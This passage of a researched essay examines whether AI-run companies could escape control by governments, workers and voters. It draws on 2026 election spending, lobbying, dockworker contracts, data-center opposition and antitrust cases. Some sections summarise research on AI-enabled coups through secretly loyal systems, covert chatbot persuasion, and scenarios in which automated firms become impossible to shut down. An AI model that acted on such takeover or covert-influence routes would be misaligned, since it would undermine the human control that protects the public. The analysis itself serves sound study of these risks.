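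AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The table shows some of the contests where the result was in doubt.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
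| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centers: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
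| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York when Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, lost. But this did little for its policies, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

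Super PACs can make their success rates look much better by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network. An industry newsletter credited it with a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups also preferred safe seats. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

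These losses are evidence against the idea that an industry can simply buy the legislature it wants. They don't show that the money hurt the candidates, since outside groups tend to spend most where a race is already difficult. We also can't tell from them how many politicians kept quiet about AI to avoid becoming the next target.

Blocking a law is easier than passing one. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Democratic victory upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. Leading the Future is therefore further from the national law it wanted. However, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that new federal regulation would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators can block an override. An automated company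 that was content with existing law would need far fewer allies in Congress than one that wanted to change it.

### Lobbying and the employees who object

AI companies continue to lobby after the election. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent another $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Some of this money supports regulation, because the companies disagree about how much oversight they want.

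The effects of lobbying are harder to see than an election result. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against big money in politics, argues that the industry's earlier spending on the Trump administration clearly gained it influence over policy. That may be right, but an administration that already favoured light regulation might have made many of the same decisions without the spending.

These are small sums for the companies involved. Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so $180 million is less than 0.01% of their combined value. Automated companies with larger fortunes could spend far more. We can only guess whether that would get them better results, and judging by South Carolina, it might only make the money a bigger issue.

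Employees may have restrained one large donor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given Leading the Future $25 million. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the same amount again. Lovely (2026) attributes the change to pressure from those staff in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. An automated company would have no staff to apply such pressure. But staff pressure may not fully explain the change, because Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group received no new donations from anyone that quarter. Its donors may have decided that the money was doing little good.

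### Changing people's minds

A company that can't buy politicians might try to persuade their voters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Persuading people without their noticing seems to be much harder. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

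AI was persuasive in both studies when it argued openly, so they conflict less than they seem to. The covert chatbot probably had fewer chances to persuade, since most people don't often ask an assistant about economic policy. It also couldn't argue very hard without being detected.

A company's choice between the two methods depends on how many people each one reaches. Suppose 10% of voters use a covertly biased assistant and 1% agree to an open conversation. If the effects matched those in the experiment, the biased assistant would move average opinion by 0.1 points and the open conversations by 0.21. Neither would have closed the 4.4-point gap in South Carolina, even if every change of opinion had become a vote. Opponents can also use AI to argue back, which is easier when they know what the company is saying.

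Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies with large investments in AI own most of the biggest social media sites. These companies could promote some opinions and bury others. We can't infer from the chatbot experiments how well that would work, because it involves no conversation. It is still conjecture that owning these sites would shield automated companies from regulation.

### Too costly to close

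A company can also gain protection without persuading anyone, if enough people depend on it. Suppose a flaw in one developer's management software does $20 million of harm a year, and each company that uses the software would lose $50,000 by switching to another product. With 100 customers, closing the developer would cost $5 million, equal to three months of harm. With 10,000 customers, it would cost $500 million, equal to 25 years of harm. A regulator would then probably leave the developer open and try to have the flaw fixed, and the developer would know this. The customers would have protected the developer without intending to when they chose its software.

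Politicians may protect an automated company even if it never lobbies them. Kulveit and colleagues note that politicians have reason to favour businesses that their constituents' prosperity depends on.

Debt spreads the dependence to people who have never used the product. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer, and lenders to either company may lose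 money too.

The Bank was warning about financial stability and did not suggest that AI companies had become impossible to close. The idea that a government would spare a harmful company to protect its lenders is conjecture, although governments rescued banks in 2008 for much the same reason.

A rescue doesn't always protect the owners. In 2009 the American government kept General Motors' factories running, but the old shareholders lost nearly everything. A government could do the same with an automated company by keeping its software running under new owners. Dependence on the company would then entrench the business but not its old owners. But the government would need staff who understood the software, and it might have stopped employing such people years earlier.

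Governments depend on some suppliers more than others. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts during a quarrel with the rocket company's chief executive, Elon Musk. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials then reviewed the contracts and found most of them vital to the Defense Department and NASA.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic was easier to replace than a company that launches military satellites, because several companies sell models that can do similar work and very few can launch such satellites. A government that wants to be able to close an automated supplier should keep at least one alternative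 in business, even if buying from two companies costs more.

### What outsiders can't see

Regulators and voters can object only to conduct they know about. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An automated company's trade secrets could include the instructions it gives its AI and how it sets prices or chooses whom to hire.

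Courts have protected such secrets even when a person's freedom was at stake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from a program whose developer kept the formula secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but required warnings about the limits of such scores.

Government files don't necessarily help outsiders either. A South Dakota newspaper asked the government how much each shop had taken in food stamps. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court let the government keep the figures secret. It ruled that the government can withhold information that businesses keep private, even without proof that publishing it would cause them substantial competitive harm.

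Trade secrecy protects a company less well against someone who sues, because a judge can order the company to show its records to the other side's lawyers and experts while keeping them from the public. An automated company might reveal more this way than an ordinary one, because its logs may contain all of its AI's instructions and decisions. But people affected by a company, such as a bakery's neighbours, have to suspect something before they can sue.

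Today an employee might warn the authorities or others about a company's wrongdoing. American law protects individuals who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. That protection does little in a company with no employees to use it. Even an AI trained to report wrongdoing couldn't do so if the owners had cut it off from the outside world.

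### Soldiers who can refuse

A government that wants to force a company to close ultimately relies on police and, if necessary, soldiers. Rulers have sometimes failed to get their cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. When a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government replaced him and other units carried out the order.

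Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways in which a government's dependence on human soldiers and police restrains it. Soldiers and police can refuse particular orders, and a government that harms the people they come from risks losing their loyalty altogether. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. AI might also let a government predict protests and stop them early.

*AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist on AI systems that are loyal only to him. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the army then buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup. The second and third dangers are the most relevant to companies, because a developer's leaders might gain power over the state without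 owning any weapons.

A coup using automated forces might succeed while most of a country's soldiers were still human, provided that enough of them hesitated. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army did not intervene.

Military robots trained to reject unlawful orders could also make refusal more reliable, because a ruler couldn't get round them by replacing one general. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this training, as well as checks for secret loyalties. But the robots would probably all refuse or all obey, depending on who controlled their training. Human soldiers restrain a ruler partly because he or she can never be sure beforehand how many will follow an order.

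All this remains a forecast. Armies already use drones and AI, but people still command, supply and repair them. The 2026 dispute over Claude shows that a developer can refuse some military uses, and that a government may respond by looking for another supplier.

### What a company may do to defend itself

Companies have long used private force, but they have usually done better with the state on their side. During the Homestead strike of 1892, Carnegie Steel brought in about 300 armed Pinkerton guards, who surrendered to the strikers after a day of fighting. The company regained its steelworks only when Pennsylvania sent in thousands of state troops.

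Companies today can hire guards and install cameras, and some use unarmed robots to patrol their property. They can't lawfully use this equipment to resist a court order. Federal law also bars anyone from flying an armed drone without permission from the aviation regulator.

American courts dealt with a simple form of automated force long before AI. An Iowa couple rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door in their unoccupied farmhouse, and it badly injured a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the state's supreme court upheld an award of $30,000 to the thief, because owners may not use deadly force just to protect an empty building. A court would probably also hold an automated bakery liable if an armed robot guarding its empty building overnight shot a thief.

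To hold out against a government, a company would have to defeat the police or control the software they depended on. A guard robot would not be enough, and no company is known to be able to do either.

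## Could workers, customers and voters resist?

People have already slowed automation in some places. American dockworkers have blocked fully automated terminals at East Coast ports until at least 2030, and in November 2026 voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Workers can refuse to work, customers can refuse to buy, and voters can refuse permission to build or operate. Automation reduces workers' leverage first, and customers' leverage later if wages shrink. Its effect on voters' leverage is more disputed. Resistance will probably keep working for some years, but people may lose the means to resist before they achieve anything lasting.

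### Ten workers who can stop everything

A strike hurts a company by stopping its output, so the number of strikers matters less than whether the company can carry on without them.

Suppose two bakeries each employed 100 people at $1,000 a week and have automated 90 of the jobs. Each takes in $200,000 a week after paying for ingredients. At one, the ten remaining workers load the vans, so no bread reaches a shop without them. At the other, they decorate cakes, which bring in $20,000 of the $200,000.

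| Who strikes | Income lost per week | Wages saved | Cost to the company | Cost per striker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 workers, before automation | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Ten van loaders | $200,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 | $19,000 |
| Ten cake decorators | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

Automation has made each loader 19 times as powerful as before. The decorators can do only a tenth of the damage the full workforce could, and their employer might stop selling decorated cakes.

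The loaders' power may not last, because it gives the company a reason to replace them. Suppose a robot that can replace ten loaders costs $3 million and works for five years. The loaders cost $2.6 million over that time, so a company that expects no strikes keeps them. A single four-week strike would add $760,000 to that cost, making the robot cheaper.

A company or government may also find other people to do the work. American air travel depended on air traffic controllers, but when many of them went on strike in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers and kept many planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work.

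### What the dockworkers won

Dockworkers are in much the same position as the van loaders. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, the union for ports from Maine to Texas, shut down container shipping there for three days. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the union's members won a 62% pay rise over six years but went back to work with automation unresolved. The two sides settled the automation issue shortly before a second strike deadline in January 2025. President Biden had declined to use his legal power to intervene in the strike, and President-elect Trump supported the union's opposition to automation.

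USMX's *Master Contract*, the resulting agreement with the port employers, bans fully automated terminals and equipment until 30 September 2030. It also bans remote operation of the cranes that unload ships. An employer who wants other technology that affects jobs must first negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. The union can therefore delay a machine for seven months or more but can't always stop it.

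An employer who breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At the current top basic rate of $54 an hour, that would pay about 32 full-time dockworkers, so an employer who had replaced many more than that might prefer to pay the fine. But if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation, the union may withhold labour, which would cost a busy terminal far more.

The ban also allows a lot of automation, because it defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes travel part of their route on their own, and workers using video control them remotely to lift and place the containers, sometimes handling several cranes each. The union won one extra job for each semi-automated crane, although in New Jersey the new jobs are in maintenance. Virginia's port plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has. According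 to Fortune (2025), the contract gives ports more leeway to modernise, as long as they hire people when they do.

On the West Coast, a separate union accepted cranes that run without operators and bargained for income instead. According to the employers' association there (PMA, 2025), registered dockworkers who can't get full-time work can qualify for a guaranteed weekly income, and the union keeps the work of maintaining the machines. Current dockworkers may do at least as well under this deal as under the East Coast's ban. But it leaves fewer people able to stop the port, which will matter if employers later want to end the guarantee.

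### Writers, and disputes over layoffs

Hollywood's writers won rules on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios agreed not to treat AI as a writer, not to force writers to use it, and to tell writers when material the studios gave them came from AI. The studios still needed the writers, because AI at the time couldn't write a usable series.

The agreement did not prevent job losses. The writers' union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, partly because of the strike and partly because studios were ordering fewer shows, which restrictions on AI could not prevent. The contract also lasted only three years, so the writers had to bargain again in 2026, when AI was far better. After a strike of nearly a year, video game performers won similar protections in 2025, including a requirement for consent to digital copies of their voices.

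Unions have also challenged particular layoffs. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs and said that an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The union took the case to the workplace tribunal and argued that calls were increasing. The bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. The union had a strong case because the system wasn't yet doing the work, and its case would have been much weaker if the system had been better.

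Companies can also automate where a union is weak. In January 2026 Hyundai's union in South Korea said no new robot would enter its plants without an agreement. But Hyundai planned to start using its humanoid robots at a factory in the US state of Georgia, where that union has no say.

A law against AI layoffs would cover workers without a union, but it would be hard to enforce. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the campaign adviser Andrew Mamo acknowledges that it is difficult to tell when automation caused a job loss. A company that wants to avoid the law could blame layoffs on weak sales, or not replace people who leave.

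### When customers stop buying

A boycott can succeed with a fairly small share of customers if the company makes little profit. Suppose an automated bakery sells 100,000 loaves a week. It spends $140,000 a week on ovens, shops and software however much it sells, plus $1.00 a loaf on ingredients. At $4.00 a loaf, its weekly profit is $160,000, and a boycott would have to remove about 53% of its sales to eliminate that profit. If competition has pushed the price down to $2.60, its profit is only $20,000, and a 12.5% drop in sales is enough.

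Customers have the most power, and can switch most easily, where companies compete closely. But boycotting one bakery for using AI achieves little if its rivals use the same AI. Customers can punish a company that is worse than its competitors much more easily than they can change a whole industry's practices.

Boycotts can also help workers who are easy to replace. When Californian farm workers went on strike in 1965, grape growers hired replacements. But most of the growers signed union contracts in 1970, after a long national boycott of grapes.

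Resistance to AI has a weaker record so far. When the language-learning company Duolingo said in 2025 that it would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do, many users promised to delete the app. In the next quarter Duolingo still had about 40% more daily users than a year earlier, though its chief executive acknowledged that the backlash had slowed growth somewhat.

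*10 reasons to resist AI*, from the activist publication Waging Nonviolence, recommends ridicule as well as boycotts. New Yorkers defaced subway advertisements for an AI companion called Friend, and this inspired a "Boycott AI" campaign. The article cites OpenAI's closure of its video business, Sora, as a sign that such methods work, but it attributes the closure to people not using the product, which could simply mean they didn't like it. Its example of 68 American cities that rejected or cancelled contracts for Flock's licence-plate cameras is better evidence, because local campaigns put pressure on identifiable officials who could cancel the contracts.

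Customers would lose power if wages disappeared. On the earlier estimate, the top tenth of American families would then receive 78% of all income. Everyone else could withhold only the spending that the other 22% pays for, and they couldn't boycott companies that sell only to other companies.

### Neighbours against data centers

Residents can oppose a data center even if they are neither workers nor customers. A data center needs land, electricity and usually a local permit, which residents can press their council to refuse.

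The number of data center projects that local opponents stop has risen quickly. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives larger totals because it also counts delays. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports figures from another tracker, Relae, for the third quarter of 2026.

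| Period | Projects | Planned investment | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At least 48 blocked or delayed | $156 billion | Data Center Watch |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion | Data Center Watch |
| July to September 2026 | 16 cancelled | $64 billion | Relae |

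The fall after March doesn't necessarily mean the opposition was fading. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the 45 projects were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The last row can't be compared with the others because it leaves out delays, but its count is more than double the seven cancellations that Relae counted in the same months of 2025.

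However, growth in the number of organised groups has slowed. Fortune (2026) reports a rise from 396 groups to 833 in the first three months of the year, but the count had reached only 843 by the summer. The groups were already active in 49 states, so they had few new places to spread to.

Opposition has not yet stopped the expansion of data centers as a whole. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centers to need by 2035. Local refusals don't always prevent construction either. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but Fortune (2026) reports that construction began weeks later.

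A developer can also try another town. If each town has a 50% chance of saying yes, the developer needs two attempts on average. At 10%, it needs ten, but applying to ten towns at once still gives it a 65% chance of at least one approval. Local opposition therefore mainly delays a project unless almost every suitable town refuses, and even then the developer could go abroad.

Delaying new data centers can still help people who want companies to automate more slowly. Scarcer computing makes AI more expensive for every company that depends on it, so a company that keeps its workers doesn't fall behind local rivals. A single union can't constrain every company in an economy this way. But opposing new data centers doesn't stop companies that already run on existing ones.

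### Do voters get what they want?

In May 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they would oppose an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that just 8% of opponents live near a data center, so most are not reacting to living beside one.

In local votes on 3 November 2026, voters turned this dislike into rules. Opponents of data centres won 40 of these votes, as voters approved 27 restrictive or critical measures and rejected 13 favourable ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters passed five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of large developments.

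These results slightly overstate national opposition, because opponents are most likely to force a vote where they are already strong. Of their 40 victories, 21 were in Ohio. Nine of the 40 were in non-binding votes. But the law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

AI's role in the elections for Congress is harder to measure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. In a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both results can be right, because an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the main reason for it. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that the economy concerned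 voters most.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win Congress. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost had records favourable to AI. But if 80% of all House Republicans had such records, we would expect about 12 of any 15 losers to have them by chance. Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom AI political groups supported also lost, but Republicans lost in general that year. Many Republican voters who opposed a local data center still voted for Republicans.

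Voters can directly refuse a data center when that is the only question on the ballot. When they choose a member of Congress, they weigh their views on AI alongside their views on prices, immigration and the president. Public dislike of AI therefore becomes policy much faster in a town than in a national legislature.

Politicians do respond to voters before they lose an election, though. Mamo observed that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached, which only the Pennsylvanian won. When the Cygnal poll asked which industries Democrats should target, voters also wanted a crackdown on AI companies. Politicians who want to crack down have public support, but few voters would punish them for doing nothing.

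Opposition to data centers is also an imperfect measure of opposition to automated companies. A resident may object to noise or higher electricity bills but be happy for a bakery to use AI. Some focus group participants connected the two, describing data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". But no American town has voted on whether a company may operate without human judgement.

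### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026 that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of resistance. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues as well as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulating until society collapses.

In his view, both accounts rely too much on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He says they leave out feedback that would slow the loss of human influence. Even fairly weak resistance of this kind could reverse the trend. Suppose each point of influence that people lose this year causes them to lose 1.2 points next year. After ten years, the annual loss is about six times as large. If resistance cuts that 1.2 to 0.9, the annual loss instead falls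 by about 65% over ten years.

Jedlička describes several ways resistance could arise. People act on what they believe is happening, as when customers who fear a bank's collapse withdraw their money and cause it. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a layoff may matter more than whether AI caused it. People who share such a belief can organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may help them organise better.

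He also expects movements to provoke counter-movements. Workers and service firms that depend on AI companies might defend them, while people who had lost jobs or independence to AI might form a movement against them. Feelings about AI could also divide people, with some becoming attached to AI companions and others rebelling against systems that told them what to do.

Countries would probably differ too. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had replaced him. An American employer could usually have dismissed him without giving a reason. These differences make a uniform worldwide outcome less likely, including the permanent and global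 loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues warn of. However, companies might move their work to the most permissive countries.

Jedlička calls the most extreme version of this process a "social singularity", in which fear of advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because it alarmed people into preventing it.

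He concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the government that suppresses it, and that past societies' success in correcting dangerous technologies doesn't guarantee that ours will do the same with AI. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them.

### What automation takes away from resistance

The best reply to Jedlička is that past resistance mostly relied on companies needing people's labour and spending, and automation would remove that need. The dockworkers could stop the ports because ships couldn't unload without them. The grape boycott worked because growers needed shoppers' money. Even the staff who objected to a political donation by OpenAI's president had influence partly because the company needed them. A company that needs neither workers nor household customers could ignore these methods.

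In the feedback example, resistance always prevents 0.3 points of further loss. Kulveit and colleagues would expect that number to shrink as people became less necessary. Once it fell below 0.2, each loss would again cause a larger one. But if Jedlička is right, the number could rise for a while, because people who are losing more have more reason to organise. His historical examples can't show which effect would be stronger, since even the Luddites lived in an economy that needed workers.

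Opposition to data centers is the best recent evidence for Jedlička's side. It relies on a town's legal right to refuse them, and residents' votes count equally whether or not they have ever had a job. But a town might find that right harder to use if its residents had no wages. Suppose a town spends $10 million a year and raises $6 million of it from residents. If wages fall and residents can pay only $2 million, a data center offering $5 million in tax would be very difficult to refuse.

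### Why timing matters

People have little reason to resist before automation affects them, and little labour left to withdraw once it is nearly complete. A simple model combines the two. If *a* is the share of work that AI does, let grievance grow in proportion to *a* and leverage in proportion to what remains:

strength of resistance = a × (1 − a)

The strength of resistance is 0.09 when AI does 10% of the work, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. If resistance changes policy only when its strength is above 0.2, it can do so only while AI does between about 28% and 72% of the work. If automation takes 40 years at a steady pace, people have about 18 years in which to act. If it takes five years, they have little more than two, and a union with a six-year contract might not bargain at all in that time.

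Fear of further automation can lengthen this period. If people act as though AI had already taken another 20% of the work, the strength of their resistance becomes (a + 0.2) × (1 − a), which stays above 0.2 from the start until AI does 80% of the work. In the five-year case, this gives people four years to resist instead of two. Most opponents of data centers don't live near one, which suggests that people can organise against a harm before it reaches them.

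The model is crude, because some workers have more leverage than others. Ten van loaders can stop a bakery that is 90% automated, but ten cake decorators can't. Resistance is most likely to work when people control something a company can't quickly get elsewhere and the law protects their right to withhold it. It is least likely to work against software that any company can buy and run in another country.

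People who win concessions early must also be able to enforce them later. The East Coast dockworkers' ban on full automation expires on 30 September 2030, and their power to renew it will depend on how many cranes can run without them by then.

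## Could governments and courts stop it?

Governments have more than enough power to stop an automated company today. A town can refuse a data center, and a government can freeze a company's bank accounts, cut off its electricity or take over the business. Governments are less able to recognize the harm, because competition law mostly doesn't restrict companies that grow by charging low prices, and because software can keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it. They might also stop wanting to act, since a state that relied on AI profits would lose one of its reasons to look after people whose work it no longer taxed.

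### A company with its own army

The English East India Company had more power than any company has today, and the British state still took it over.

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 to trade with Asia. Its troops won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament took its powers away in stages.

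| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million to save it from bankruptcy, limited its dividends, and made it show ministers its letters from India about revenue, government and war |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct how the company governed India |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Ended its trading business, but left it to govern India |
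| 1858 | Transferred India and the company's army to the Crown |
| 1873 | Ordered its dissolution, which took effect on 1 June 1874 |

The East India Company sometimes defeated attempts to control it. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against it, King George III let it be known that he would treat the bill's supporters as enemies, and the House of Lords rejected it. Parliament passed a milder act the next year. The company lost India only after its own Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857. Parliament passed an act on 2 August 1858 transferring the company's rule to the Crown, which took charge on 1 November.

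Parliament could do this largely because the company needed it to renew its charter about every twenty years, and Parliament could set new terms each time. In 1773 the company also needed a loan. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, within reach of British courts. When the Crown took over the army, many of the company's European soldiers protested that nobody had asked them, and about 10,000 accepted a discharge, but they didn't fight to keep the company in power.

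Parliament also made it easy for the owners to give up control of the company by letting them keep their wealth. From 1834 they received dividends of 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes, and at the end they got £200 for every £100 of stock.

### Where the comparison fails

In some ways, an automated company would be easier for a government to take over than the East India Company was. It would have no army, and its computers may be an hour's drive from the capital, whereas a letter from London took months to reach Calcutta.

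But the East India Company relied on people, who could change employers. Most of the officials who collected taxes for the company in October 1858 collected them for the Crown in November. A government that seized an automated company might need the developer's help to make its software follow new orders. If copies of the software ran in five countries, a government that seized the computers in one would leave copies in the other four that could keep running.

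*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes a harder case. In version 1c of Critch's production web story, some people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down. The governments can't do it without a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. A government might win such a war and still have no way to feed its citizens. The British state never faced this problem, because Britain could survive without the company.

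Parliament also took 85 years to get from the first loan to the takeover, and automation might leave governments much less time.

The people of India gained little when power over them passed from a company to a government they couldn't vote out. So even if a state can take control of automated companies, the people those companies harm won't necessarily control the state.

### Cheap bread and competition law

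Governments can act only against harm they recognise. Critch expects courts to miss the harm in the production web because American competition law relies on the consumer welfare standard. Under this standard, courts ask whether a company's conduct hurts consumers, for example through higher prices, lower quality or less choice, rather than whether the company has become too powerful. The legal scholar Robert Bork made the case for the standard in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), and the Supreme Court quoted him with approval a year later.

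Suppose an automated bakery makes a loaf for $2.40 and sells it for $2.60, while bakeries with human staff can't make one for less than $3.20. The other bakeries close. The automated bakery has broken no competition law, because it covers its costs and its customers save money.

Even a price of $2.00 would be hard to challenge. Since *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a rival alleging predatory pricing has to show that the price is below cost and that the company is likely to recover its losses later by charging more. If the bakery then raised its price to $4.00, the high price alone wouldn't be illegal. The bakery would break the law if it bought its rivals to escape competition, fixed prices with them or shut newcomers out.

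Critch is therefore right about a company that becomes dominant by charging low prices. But the standard covers more than he suggests. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, which is free to use. Google had paid other companies to make it the default search engine, which let it charge advertisers more. In 2022 another judge stopped the publisher Penguin Random House from buying a rival because the merger would have reduced what authors earned, even though authors are sellers, not consumers. This protection for sellers would matter less in an automated economy, since a company that buys only from other automated companies has no human suppliers to underpay.

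Companies must also obey laws other than competition law. If a company drained a town's water supply, the town could sue under environmental and property law without proving that anyone had been overcharged. For the production web scenario to end as it does, governments would have to stop enforcing those laws too.

### What the RealPage case could reach

Competition law is best at recognising harm in the form of high prices, and a recent American case tested how well it works when software sets them. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. A landlord with empty flats normally has to guess whether the landlord across the street is about to cut rents. If both give their private figures to the same software, and it recommends that both not cut rents, neither has to guess what the other will do.

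ProPublica reported on the software in October 2022, and renters soon began to sue. The Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that the software used landlords' private data to set rents and had features designed to limit rent cuts. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information.

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026). RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, though it may still train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's case against landlords. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the terms last seven years but could end after four. RealPage paid no damages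 and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025).

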